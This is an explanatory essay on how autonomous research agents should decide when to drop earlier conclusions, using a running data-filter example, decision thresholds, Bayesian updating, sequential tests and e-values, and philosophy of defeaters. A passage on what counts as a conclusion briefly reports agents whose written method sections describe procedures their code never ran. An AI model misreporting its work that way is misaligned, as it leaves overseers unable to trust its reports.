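# How an autonomous research agent should decide when to discard its own conclusions

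## What it means for a research agent to discard a conclusion

A research agent is an AI model that uses tools to plan, run and interpret research over a long period, with little or no human help. It might train other models, analyse scientific data or review the literature on a topic. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents 12 to 24 hours on each of five machine-learning problems. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) ran one agent on a single problem for about ten weeks.

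An agent cannot keep every question open during a long task, so it settles some early and builds on the answers. If one of those answers is false, the mistake carries into the later work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing AI agents, warns that their mistakes can "propagate and compound". An agent therefore needs to know when to give up a conclusion it has already reached.

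### The parts of an agent

An agent is a model together with its scaffold. The model is in practice a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce the next stretch of text. On its own, it only writes text. The scaffold is the software around the model that prompts it, runs its tools and stores its notes. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes the scaffold as a loop that formats a prompt, passes on the model's tool calls, appends the results to the conversation and repeats until some stopping condition is met.

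The context is the text a model can see when it produces its next step, including its own earlier output. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe how it grows as $c_{t+1} = f(c_t, a_t, o_t)$, where the new context depends on the old context $c_t$, the model's action $a_t$ and the resulting observation $o_t$. The model chooses each action based on the context, and the model itself normally doesn't change during a run. So a finding from Monday affects Wednesday's work only through text or code that the agent can still access.

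A trace is the full record of an agent's steps, tool results and written reasoning in one run. On a long run, the trace outgrows the size limit of the agent's context. The agent may then read a claim in its notes when the evidence for it is no longer in its context.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rewards some outcomes, and training adjusts the model to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers can instil habits this way, including discarding conclusions too rarely or too often.

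### The research loop

Safdar and Saadeldin's agent had to find out whether an image classifier with an unusual internal design could compete with standard ones. It went round the same loop about a hundred times:

1. It starts from a question, which the researchers set in a written brief along with the constraints and the computing budget. It also reads its own research log.
2. It proposes a hypothesis: one change to the design, with a written reason for expecting an improvement.
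3. It edits the code, logs the plan, submits one training job and ends its turn until the job has finished.
4. It reads the accuracy off the training log and compares it with the best design so far.
5. It notes the result and a short interpretation in the research log. If the change beat the best design, the agent commits it to the code, where it becomes the new baseline. If not, the agent takes the change out again.
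6. It proposes the next change, on top of whatever now stands.

*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes a simpler version, Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch*, in which the agent edits the code, runs a short training job and discards the edit unless the score has gone up.

Wang and colleagues put the general form in two steps. First the agent updates its beliefs. If $H_t$ is its current set of hypotheses and $e_t$ the evidence that has just come in, the new set is

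$$H_{t+1} = U(H_t, e_t).$$

Then it designs the next search or experiment, $q_{t+1}$, from the new set and the goal $G$ of the research:

$$q_{t+1} = D(H_{t+1}, G).$$

An agent adopts and discards conclusions in the update, $U$. Wang and colleagues point out that programmers get an immediate pass or fail from a test suite, while evidence in research is sparse and arrives late. An agent that waited for certainty would hardly get past its first question, so it has to accept some conclusions provisionally and move on.

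### What counts as a conclusion

A conclusion is a claim the agent has accepted and relies on in later steps. This reliance distinguishes it from a hypothesis, which the agent is still testing, so it designs experiments that check the hypothesis and avoids experiments that assume it is true. A raw result is the output of an experiment, such as an accuracy of 83.1% in run 14, and it stays in the log even if its interpretation changes.

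When Ríos-García and colleagues analysed agents' traces, they labelled each step as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing a prediction, justifying a conclusion, updating a belief or committing to a hypothesis. A hypothesis becomes a conclusion when the agent commits to it, and nothing obliges the agent to run a test first. By contrast, *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (2026) describes a system that marks a pilot result as exploratory and requires a full-scale test before anyone writes a general conclusion. In one project, a pilot on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, looked promising, but the system blocked the wider claim because the larger follow-up experiments were missing.

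A claim written in a report can differ from what the agent did or relied on. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues failures that include method sections describing a procedure the code never carried out. An agent can also rely on a conclusion it never wrote down. In Safdar and Saadeldin's loop, every accepted change became part of the code underneath all later experiments, whether or not the agent thought about it again. A list of an agent's conclusions therefore has to draw on its default settings as well as its notes.

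### The data filter: an invented example

In an invented example, an agent has to raise a model's accuracy. On day one it trains the model twice, once on all the data and once after a filter has removed examples that look mislabelled. The version trained on filtered data scores two percentage points higher. The agent writes "the filter adds two points" in its notes and makes the filtered data its default. It then runs six experiments on other questions, all using the filtered data. On day three it reruns the day-one comparison and finds no gain.

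What should the agent do?

### Discarding and its near relatives

Discarding a conclusion means no longer relying on it, or on anything that rested only on it, while keeping a record that the agent held it and why the agent dropped it. In the filter example, the agent would take the filter out of the default settings, check the six experiments for findings that have no other support, and write down what happened. Discarding the conclusion would not establish that the filter does nothing, which is a new claim that needs its own evidence. One rerun that shows no effect may be as weak a basis for that claim as one good run was for the old one.

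Several other responses can look like discarding a conclusion. The easiest is to add a caveat: the agent notes that the gain "may not be robust" but keeps training on filtered data. This changes what the agent writes without changing its research, a pattern that Fei and colleagues found to be very common. In a finished report, the difference between qualifying a conclusion and discarding it may matter little. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes a procedure for cleaning up such reports that keeps claims supported by independent evidence, corrects those the evidence contradicts, and qualifies or removes the rest, without sharply distinguishing the last two. An agent in the middle of a run does need that distinction, because its next experiment can still depend on a qualified conclusion.

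Narrowing a claim means giving up part of it, for example by concluding that the filter helps only when training data are scarce. This is often the right choice, as one of Safdar and Saadeldin's cases shows. Their agent tested mixup, a training technique that blends pairs of images. On CIFAR-10, with ten classes and a small model, switching mixup off gained 0.68 points. On CIFAR-100, with a hundred classes and a larger model, switching it on gained 0.77. The first finding was sound under its original conditions, and the mistake was applying it to the new ones. *CauProphet* (2026) describes a system for building up causal knowledge that guards against this mistake by storing findings made under different conditions separately. A narrower claim still needs evidence, though. If the agent has never varied the amount of data, it is only guessing that the filter helps when data are scarce, even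 if that guess would let it keep part of its old conclusion.

An agent can also suspend judgement. It treats the filter as an open hypothesis again, builds nothing further on it and puts the six experiments on hold until it has the result of a better test. Discarding the conclusion goes further, because the agent must also find new support for findings that rested only on the filter or drop them. Suspending judgement makes sense when a decisive test needs few resources and can be run soon. If the agent never runs the test, it has in effect discarded the conclusion without dealing with the work that depended on it.

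Discarding a conclusion does not require deleting the record of it, which is usually a bad idea. When Safdar and Saadeldin's agent rejected a change, it removed the change from the working code but kept the log entry. CauProphet likewise keeps earlier versions of an explanation, with the reason for each revision. An agent without such a record may propose the same filter again on day five, see another lucky run and accept it again. The record also lets an agent retest a rejected idea under different conditions. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent went back to strong image augmentation, which had failed at small scale, and it succeeded at larger scale. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, give an example from chemistry of how useful records of failures can be. In 2016 Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished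 failed syntheses, and it chose conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds better than experienced chemists did.

Finally, the agent might change the goal. It could drop the question of accuracy and report instead that the filter makes training faster. That may be true, but the original question still has a doubtful answer. Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent's question can shift. The accumulated evidence may show that the question was badly posed, in which case the agent is right to reformulate it. Or the question may drift towards whatever the agent has been doing lately; their example is an agent that sets out to study the theoretical limits of reasoning in language models and ends up working on benchmarks for prompt wording. They want the agent to justify any new question from the evidence before adopting it.

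### Two ways to go wrong

Entrenchment is keeping or strengthening a conclusion because the agent already holds it rather than because the evidence supports it. Premature discarding is giving up a conclusion or line of work because of evidence too weak to count against it.

Garikaparthi and colleagues saw an agent built on GPT-5 make opposite mistakes in two runs of the same problem, which was about how a learning system reuses past experience. In one run, the agent started three training jobs, found their logs empty, treated this as a failure and cancelled all three after 52 minutes, and its final score was zero. In the other, it started a job that hung immediately. The log showed the same start-up line at every check, but the agent continued to treat the job as running through more than 55 monitoring messages.

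In both runs, the agent saw a log with no new entries. A rule to treat this as a sign that the job had died would have rescued the run that hung, but roughly the same rule ruined the run with three jobs. A rule to keep waiting would have had the opposite effect. Another piece of evidence, such as whether the job was still using the processor, might have helped in both runs.

Some failures to follow evidence are neither of these. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports a test in which researchers altered biological data to support a different answer. Agents followed the reversed evidence in only 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. But they saw each version of the data under the same prompt, with no earlier work of their own, so they were not protecting a conclusion they had reached earlier in the run. They may have relied on knowledge from training.

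An agent cannot both keep fewer false conclusions and discard fewer true ones just by becoming more or less willing to discard them. Suppose it holds 100 conclusions, of which 80 are true and 20 false, and reruns the test behind each one twice. Each rerun independently has an 80% chance of contradicting a false conclusion and a 20% chance of contradicting a true one. If the agent discards a conclusion when either rerun contradicts it, it keeps about one false conclusion and discards about 29 true ones. If it discards a conclusion only when both reruns contradict it, it keeps about seven false ones and discards about three true ones. Which rule is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. To reduce both errors at once, the agent needs better evidence or a better interpretation of the evidence it has.

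The same difficulty arises when developers use tests to improve an agent. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) includes a task on the "courage to quit", in which the agent reads a set of tuning logs and should recommend stopping an unproductive line of work. This is worth testing, but an agent that always recommended stopping would pass. Anthropic advises developers to include both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not, because testing only one kind produces agents that lean too far in one direction.

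Wang and colleagues trace the tension back to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines and organisms, where it is called the stability–adaptivity trade-off. A system has to ignore some disturbances in order to settle, but if it ignores them all, it breaks when conditions change. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby proposed two loops, a fast one that absorbs ordinary disturbances and a slow one that revises the system's standards when the disturbances persist. This suggests that an agent should tolerate a single odd result but respond to a run of them, though it doesn't settle how long the run has to be.

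On day three, the agent with the data filter has one comparison in the filter's favour and one that shows nothing. If the filter works and the agent drops it, the model loses two points of accuracy and the agent may also discard some sound experiments. If the filter does nothing and the agent keeps it, every experiment from day four onwards will also depend on it.

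## How much contrary evidence is enough

After one failed rerun, whether the agent should stop relying on the data filter depends on how likely the filter still is to work and how much harm each possible mistake would do. A short decision-theory calculation combines the two.

### The cost threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that a conclusion is true given all the evidence so far, $K$ the cost of keeping it if it is false, and $D$ the cost of dropping it if it is true. Keeping the conclusion does harm only if it is false, so the expected cost of keeping it is $(1-p)K$. Discarding it does harm only if it is true, so the expected cost of discarding it is $pD$. Discarding is the better choice when

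$$pD < (1-p)K, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{K}{K+D}.$$

If keeping a false conclusion is as harmful as dropping a true one, the agent should drop any conclusion whose probability of being true, $p$, is below 0.5. If keeping a false conclusion is nine times as harmful, the threshold rises to 0.9, and the agent should drop even some conclusions that are probably true. This assumes that the agent can estimate $p$ accurately, which is far from certain.

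Doctors face the same choice when they have to decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out the probabilities of disease at which a doctor should withhold treatment, test further or treat at once. A review by de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, shows how much such a threshold can depend on the stakes. In one study of patients with HIV, doctors' choices implied that they would treat an unstable hospital patient for tuberculosis at a probability of 3.4%, but a stable one only at about 80%.

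The review also found that most doctors said they would not treat below a probability of 20% to 50%, while the threshold calculated from the harms of the disease and the treatment was 2% to 3%. One explanation de Rooij and colleagues consider is that doctors mind the harm they cause by treating more than the harm they allow by not treating. Requiring an agent to write down its $K$ and $D$ at least makes such a preference visible.

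### Why the cost of keeping a false conclusion grows

In the filter example, $D$ and $K$ can be counted in experiments. If the filter works and the agent drops it, the agent unnecessarily reruns the six experiments that already rely on it, so $D$ is 6 (leaving aside the lost accuracy). If the filter does nothing, the agent will eventually have to rerun those six whether or not it keeps the filter now, so $K$ counts only the further experiments it runs on filtered data before finding the mistake. With six more experiments planned, $K$ is 6 and the threshold is 0.5. With 54 more planned, $K$ is 54 and the threshold is 0.9. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent went through its loop about a hundred times, so 54 is plausible.

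The mistake may also never be found. Then all twelve findings that depend on the filter, the six the agent already has and the six to come, go into the final report. If each does as much harm as five wasted experiments, the total harm is 60 experiments. Subtracting the six reruns the agent never did makes $K$ 54 again.

Agents can quickly build a lot of work on a false finding. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined the records of agents on a model-training task called the speedrun. Rerunning the same configuration changed the result by more than most of the agents' changes did. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 built on an improvement that was not real.

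$D$ also grows, because each finished experiment is another that the agent might rerun needlessly. Late in a run, with 54 experiments done and six to go, the threshold would be 0.1 if it depended only on the work of rerunning experiments. At that threshold, the agent should keep the filter unless it is nearly sure that the filter fails. The only reason to discard it on weaker evidence is the harm of a false report. The agent therefore risks the least work by testing a conclusion early, before much depends on it.

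### What one rerun does to the probability

Suppose the agent gave the filter an 80% chance of working before day three. Bayes' rule gives the new probability after a rerun that shows no gain:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p \cdot P(\text{no gain} \mid \text{works})}{p \cdot P(\text{no gain} \mid \text{works}) + (1-p) \cdot P(\text{no gain} \mid \text{does nothing})}$$

A strong rerun, with full-length training and several random seeds, might show no gain 20% of the time if the filter works and 90% of the time if it does nothing. Then

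$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.16}{0.34} \approx 0.47.$$

A weak rerun, with one short training job, might show no gain 60% of the time even if the filter works, and 95% of the time if it does nothing. Then

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.6}{0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.48}{0.67} \approx 0.72.$$

Both reruns logged "no gain". If $K = D$, the threshold is 0.5. The strong rerun lowers the probability that the filter helps to just below that threshold, and the weak rerun leaves it well above. An agent that dropped the filter after the weak rerun would be discarding it too early. Research agents have made this mistake, dropping hypotheses after tests with too little power to count against them.

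If $K = 9D$, both results fall below the threshold of 0.9, but so did the original 0.8. With that threshold, the agent should have tested the filter again before building on it. The bad rerun on day three only makes an existing problem obvious.

### Retesting as a third option

The agent can also pay for another test before deciding. Let $c$ be the cost of the test, $a$ the chance that it contradicts the conclusion if the conclusion is true, and $b$ the chance that it supports the conclusion if the conclusion is false. If the agent then does whatever the result favours, its expected cost is

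$$c + p\,a\,D + (1-p)\,b\,K.$$

Retesting is worthwhile when this is lower than both $(1-p)K$ and $pD$. For a strong rerun of the filter comparison, $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.1. The table gives the better choice without retesting, and then the most that one strong rerun would be worth.

| Evidence so far | $p$ | If $K = D$ | If $K = 9D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-one result only | 0.80 | Keep; rerun worth up to 0.02$D$ | Discard; rerun worth up to 0.46$D$ |
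| Weak rerun, no gain | 0.72 | Keep; rerun worth up to 0.11$D$ | Discard; rerun worth up to 0.32$D$ |
| Strong rerun, no gain | 0.47 | Discard; rerun worth up to 0.32$D$ | Discard; rerun worth nothing |

A test is worth running only if some possible result would change the decision. In the last cell, even a clear gain on the next rerun would bring $p$ back up to only 0.88, below 0.9, so the rerun isn't worth running. When $K = D$, the same rerun is well worth running, because at 0.47 the decision is close and either result would settle it.

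*AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that uses a simpler rule of this kind to decide whether to adopt a new finding. The team estimates how much the score varies between runs of identical code. It accepts an improvement larger than two standard deviations, reruns a smaller one with a new random seed, and rejects any change that doesn't improve the score. If the scores from identical runs of the filter comparison had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the agent would have rerun the comparison before accepting the two-point gain from day one. The rule doesn't consider how much harm a wrong decision would do, so the agents apply the same threshold to a minor setting and to the foundation of the whole project.

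When an agent retests an old result, it gives up the chance to test something new. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, measured how five language models handled this tradeoff in a simulated laboratory. Each model had 60 noisy measurements to find a good candidate among 160,000, and could use any of them to remeasure an earlier candidate. On an artificial problem, the best simple scripted strategies used roughly 24% to 38% of their measurements on repeats. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75% to 94%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14% and often chose its final candidate from a single measurement. All five models finished with a worse candidate than the simplest script.

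A fixed quota of retests would not have solved this. On two sets of real protein data, with noise at the level of the real experiment, the best scripts repeated at most 1% of their measurements. The models that retested heavily cut back when Karim and Keon gave them a list of untried candidates, which suggests that they had been repeating measurements for lack of anything else to try, rather than to be careful. The models had no tools and no notes beyond a history of their measurements, so an agent with a full scaffold might behave differently.

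### The danger of checking again and again

Suppose an agent rechecks a true conclusion after every experiment, and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly contradicting it. Over twenty independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

If the agent discards a conclusion at the first failed check, it will probably discard a true one, because it ignores the checks that passed. If each check catches a false conclusion 80% of the time and wrongly rejects a true one 5% of the time, a failure divides the odds that the conclusion is true by 16 and a pass multiplies them by 4.75, so two passes more than make up for one failure.

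Rerunning a comparison can also protect a false conclusion. If the filter does nothing, a strong rerun still shows a gain 10% of the time, so an agent that keeps rerunning until it sees a gain has a better than even chance of getting one within seven attempts.

Statisticians call this problem optional stopping, and human researchers do it too. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

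Agents that rewrite their own instructions run the same risk at high speed. In *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), small language models solved school mathematics and science questions while another model suggested edits to their prompts. The usual rule is to keep an edit if the score on a small test set goes up. When no real improvement was available, agents following this rule adopted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of those edits replaced a prompt that was at least as good as the new one.

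In principle, an agent that applied Bayes' rule to every result, including the tests its conclusion passed, could check the evidence as often as it liked. In practice, its prior has to be what it actually believed before it saw the data. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform, calls it folklore that stopping rules don't affect Bayesian measures of evidence, because this is true only under specific conditions.

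### Sequential tests and e-values

Abraham Wald's remedy was a test designed for repeated looks at the data. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, compares two exact hypotheses by a running likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one of them predicts the results so far. For the filter, the agent starts at 1 and multiplies by

$$\frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{does nothing})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{works})}$$

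after every rerun. It chooses in advance an acceptable chance $\alpha$ of dropping a filter that works and an acceptable chance $\beta$ of keeping one that does nothing. It drops the filter when the ratio reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, keeps it when the ratio falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, and otherwise runs the comparison again.

With both error rates at 5%, the limits on the ratio are 19 and 1/19. A strong rerun with no gain multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and one with a gain divides it by 8. Two strong reruns in a row with no gain bring it to 20.25, and the agent drops the filter. Two in a row with a gain bring it to 1/64, and the agent keeps the filter. A weak rerun with no gain multiplies the ratio by only about 1.6, so the agent would need seven in a row to drop the filter. An agent with a large $K$ would choose a smaller $\beta$ and accept a larger $\alpha$. Wald and Wolfowitz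 proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than this one.

Wald's test needs an exact probability for every result under both hypotheses, but an agent can rarely say precisely what it would see if its conclusion were false. E-values relax this requirement. An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Ramdas and colleagues explain it as the money a gambler has after starting with one unit and betting against the hypothesis at odds that are fair if it is true. No betting strategy makes money on average if the hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against it.

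The multipliers in the filter example fit this description. If the filter works, a strong rerun multiplies the gambler's fortune by 4.5 with probability 0.2 and by 0.125 with probability 0.8, so the average multiplier is exactly 1. Jean Ville proved that the chance of such a fortune *ever* reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, however often the agent looks and for whatever reason it stops. With $\alpha$ set at 5%, the agent discards the conclusion if the fortune reaches 20.

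ZayxShawn tried this on the self-editing agents. The old and new prompts answer the same questions, and the test counts only the questions that exactly one prompt answers correctly. It multiplies the fortune by 1.5 when the new prompt is the correct one and by 0.5 when the old prompt is. It adopts the new prompt when the fortune reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. When no real improvement was available, agents using this test adopted almost nothing. But the test also missed some real gains. When a modest improvement of 18 percentage points was available, the usual rule achieved the full gain and the e-value test achieved 14 points. The guarantee applies to each decision separately, so an agent that tests twenty useless edits at the 5% level can still expect to adopt up to one of them.

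### POPPER

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that combines e-values with language-model agents that design their own tests. POPPER takes a hypothesis in plain language, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", and tries to refute the claim that no such relationship exists.

1. A design agent proposes a measurable consequence to test. It sees the names of the available data columns but not the data, so it cannot pick a test because it already knows the answer.
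2. A separate model call checks that the test is relevant, meaning that "no relationship" really would imply no effect in this test.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect.
4. POPPER converts the p-value $p_i$ into an e-value, $e_i = \kappa\, p_i^{\kappa-1}$, with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, and multiplies it into the running total.
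5. If the total reaches $1/\alpha$, POPPER accepts the hypothesis. If not, it designs another test, until it runs out of attempts.

For ZAP70, the first test found nothing and halved the total to 0.5. The second gave a p-value of 0.0088 and raised the total to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, and the fourth raised the total to 30.78, above the limit of 10 for $\alpha = 0.1$.

Huang and colleagues shuffled data to create hypotheses that were certainly false. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of these across three sets of problems, in line with the 10% it allows. When they combined the p-values by an older method that doesn't correct for optional stopping, the rate rose to between 17% and 31%. But combining p-values correctly doesn't compensate for a bad test. Without the relevance check, false acceptances reached 34% on one set of problems, and with the weaker Claude 3.5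 Haiku they reached 78%. The most common cause of failure was the model misreading its own p-values.

POPPER controls the risk of accepting a false hypothesis, but it accepted only 58% to 64% of the true ones. An agent that discarded every conclusion POPPER failed to confirm would throw away about four in ten of its true conclusions.

To limit premature discarding, the agent has to bet against the conclusion it holds. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Outgrow a Theory*, built a system that does this with equations for simulated physical processes. It gives up its current type of equation only when an e-value against the whole type passes a fixed limit, which is 40 for the first theory and higher for each later one. When the current theory was adequate, the system revised it needlessly in 1.9% of cases, compared with 6.8% for a version that revised whenever the equations fitted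 badly. The full system also found the right equation more often, in 89.5% of 400 test cases against 62%, so its caution did not stop it from replacing false theories.

### Discard conditions set in advance

Error rates mean little if the agent can choose what counts as failure after seeing the results. One precaution is to write down a discard condition when accepting the conclusion. On day one, the agent could have written, "If three full-length reruns with new seeds give an average gain below one point, drop the filter."

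A case from October 2026 shows how hard it can be to write such a condition well. AITRAP is an online platform where language-model agents explore problems by adding nodes to a public record that nobody can edit afterwards. The agents can also register claims about the platform and challenge each other's claims. *How a Prediction Dies* (Lei and Lei, 2026) follows a claim about "bridges", nodes that link one problem area to another. Five of the first nine bridges came from one family of nodes, and the claim was that this family would keep its majority.

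The claim, as first registered on 19 October, was untestable because it did not define a bridge, the family or the data that would decide the matter. Challenges from other agents led to three more versions. The second defined membership of the family. In the third, the author committed to judging the claim on the first snapshot with at least 20 bridges, and to declaring it refuted if no such snapshot appeared by 25 November. The fourth combined these clauses with a 50% threshold and added a calibration check that required the author's program to classify the nine original bridges correctly before judging the claim. The deciding snapshot arrived on 25 October. The family had 9 of 79 bridges, or 11.4%, so the author declared the claim refuted.

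The program had failed its calibration check on the first attempt because it compared a shortened identifier with full-length ones, found no matches and reported 0 of 79. The wrong count would have led to the same verdict here, but the bug would also have produced a zero, and a refutation, if the family had held every bridge on the platform. An agent with the data filter could take a similar precaution by first checking that its rerun script detects a gain from a change known to help.

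This is one event on one platform. Lei Zhenbing, one of the two authors, founded AITRAP and is the human behind the agent that made the claim, so the case is weak evidence of what an agent would do on its own. The final condition was written more than three days before the deciding snapshot, but its author had already seen part of the data. The condition also did not account for uncertainty. When Lei and Lei accounted for many bridges coming from the same few creators, the upper end of their interval reached 51.6%, although more than 96% of their simulated samples stayed below 50%.

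### Can a fixed condition foresee what research turns up?

Research often goes wrong in ways that nobody listed beforehand. The statistician George Barnard raised a related objection to Wald's approach in 1947. Ramdas and colleagues recount his point that experimenters think again after every batch of results and may change the experiment, whereas a stopping rule treats all those decisions as if they had been made at the start.

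E-values solve much of this problem because the agent can stop, continue or switch to a different experiment without losing the guarantee. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that they are formally equivalent to methods statisticians already use for trials whose design changes midway. The claim under test has to stay fixed, and so does each bet until its result is in. Ma and colleagues' system chooses each new experiment based on the last one, but it can't alter the theory it is testing until that theory has failed. It can also reject a theory without having a better one. When the researchers left the true mechanism out of its library of possible revisions, it correctly reported in 88% of cases that no revision in the library would work.

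An agent should sometimes discard a conclusion even if its discard condition hasn't been met. If it discovers on day four that the filter had been deleting test examples as well as training examples, it should drop the day-one result immediately, regardless of its condition about three reruns. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists several good reasons to stop a line of research that don't involve a statistical limit, including results that show the problem needs reformulating. So a discard condition works best as a commitment to act if it is met, while leaving the agent free to discard the conclusion for other reasons. The agent needs to be much more suspicious of new reasons to *keep* a conclusion once its condition has been met. For example, AITRAP changed its reward rules during the test, which may explain why the family lost its majority. Lei and Lei offer this explanation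 as a hypothesis for later and still accept the refutation.

### Does past effort count as evidence?

The cost threshold leaves out computing time the agent has already spent. This follows the standard view of sunk costs, that past spending is irrelevant, as summarized in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a study of escalating commitment in language models. The six experiments in the filter example count towards $D$ only because the agent might have to run them again.

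Some economists think the standard advice to ignore sunk costs is too simple. Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, consider an investor who no longer remembers why a project looked promising, so a large early investment is a clue that there were once good reasons for it. In their experiment, people with full information were less eager to finish a project when they had already spent more on it. When the experimenters limited what people could remember, those who had spent more were more eager to finish.

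An agent on a long run is in a similar position once the evidence for a conclusion has dropped out of its context. If its notes show that it tested the filter in forty runs before adopting it, that is a reason for a higher $p$. Forty runs that only used the filter don't justify a higher $p$, because they would look much the same whether or not the filter worked. It is better to keep the results in the notes, because an agent that can reread the evidence learns nothing more from how many runs produced it.

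McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, add that past spending can matter because it leaves less money and time. An agent that has used nine-tenths of its computing budget may be unable to redo six experiments, so if it dropped a true conclusion, it would lose those findings permanently. That raises $D$ and lowers the threshold, but it doesn't make the filter more likely to work.

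## Which belief is at fault, and what falls with it

Once an agent has estimated the probability that its data filter works, a threshold helps it decide whether to drop the filter. The agent still has to work out whether the filter is at fault. The rerun on day three could have shown no gain because the filter does nothing, because the rerun script has a bug, or because of bad luck. If the agent does drop the filter, it then has to sort through six later experiments to see which results still hold.

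### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Philosophers call a reason that removes support for a belief a defeater. John Pollock (1987), in *Defeasible Reasoning*, starts from some reason $P$ for believing $Q$. A defeater is a further fact, compatible with $P$, that stops $P$ from being a reason to believe $Q$. Pollock distinguishes two kinds:

- A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe that $Q$ is false.
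- An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the connection between $P$ and $Q$: it suggests that $P$ could easily have been true even if $Q$ were false.

John Pollock's standard example is an object that looks red. A reliable witness's report that the object is white rebuts the belief that it is red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on the object undercuts the belief, because a white object would also look red under that lamp.

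In the filter example, $P$ is "the model trained on filtered data scored two points higher" and $Q$ is "the filter improves accuracy". The null rerun is a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that the filter does not improve accuracy. Suppose the agent then finds on day four that the filtering script had copied a few hundred test examples into the filtered training set. This leak is an undercutting defeater, because training on some of the test answers would probably have raised the model's score whether or not the filter helps.

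The leak is no evidence that the filter fails, and the filter may work perfectly well on clean data. The agent should stop relying on it all the same. To see why, leave the null rerun aside and suppose that the agent gave the filter an 80% chance of working after day one. If the day-one comparison was as informative as a strong rerun, the gain had multiplied the odds by 0.8/0.1, or 8. Without that factor, the odds are

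$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \div 8 = 0.5, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{1}{3}.$$

After the leak, the filter has a one in three chance of working, which is what the agent believed before it ran anything. That is below the threshold of 0.5 that applies when both mistakes are equally harmful. The leak lowers the probability more than the strong null rerun, which only brought it down to 0.47, even though the leak is not evidence against the filter. If the agent had another good reason to trust the filter, such as published trials, that reason would still hold and might be enough to keep the conclusion.

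Undercutting matters even more when a conclusion has passed many tests. If the agent had repeated the comparison forty times on the leaked data and seen a gain each time, one rerun without a gain would hardly count against the conclusion, but discovering the leak would discredit all forty results as evidence.

New information can also undermine the agent's reason for discarding a conclusion. The agent might discover that its leak detector had compared file names instead of images, and that the training set contained no test examples after all. The day-one result would then be good evidence again, which is another reason to keep a record of discarded conclusions.

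### The Duhem–Quine problem

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment can never test a hypothesis in isolation. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point from physics to knowledge in general in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). Applied to the filter, the argument runs as follows:

1. The hypothesis $H$, "the filter improves accuracy", predicts nothing about the rerun by itself. The agent must also assume that the script applies the filter ($A_1$), that it loads the right data ($A_2$), that the evaluation program measures accuracy correctly ($A_3$), and that the noise is too small to hide two points ($A_4$).
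2. The predicted gain, $O$, therefore follows only from the whole bundle: $(H \land A_1 \land A_2 \land A_3 \land A_4) \rightarrow O$.
3. The rerun shows no gain: $\lnot O$.
4. So at least one member of the bundle is false: $\lnot H \lor \lnot A_1 \lor \lnot A_2 \lor \lnot A_3 \lor \lnot A_4$.
5. Any one of the five being false would explain the result, so logic alone does not determine which to give up.

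Quine went further and held that a person can keep any belief by making drastic enough changes to their other beliefs. An agent could defend its filter forever by blaming something new after each failed rerun.

Blaming another assumption is sometimes right, though. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained the irregular orbit of Uranus by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and observers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. In 1859 he explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way. Astronomers searched for that planet, Vulcan, for decades, but it did not exist. Newton's theory of gravity was at fault, and Einstein's replaced it.

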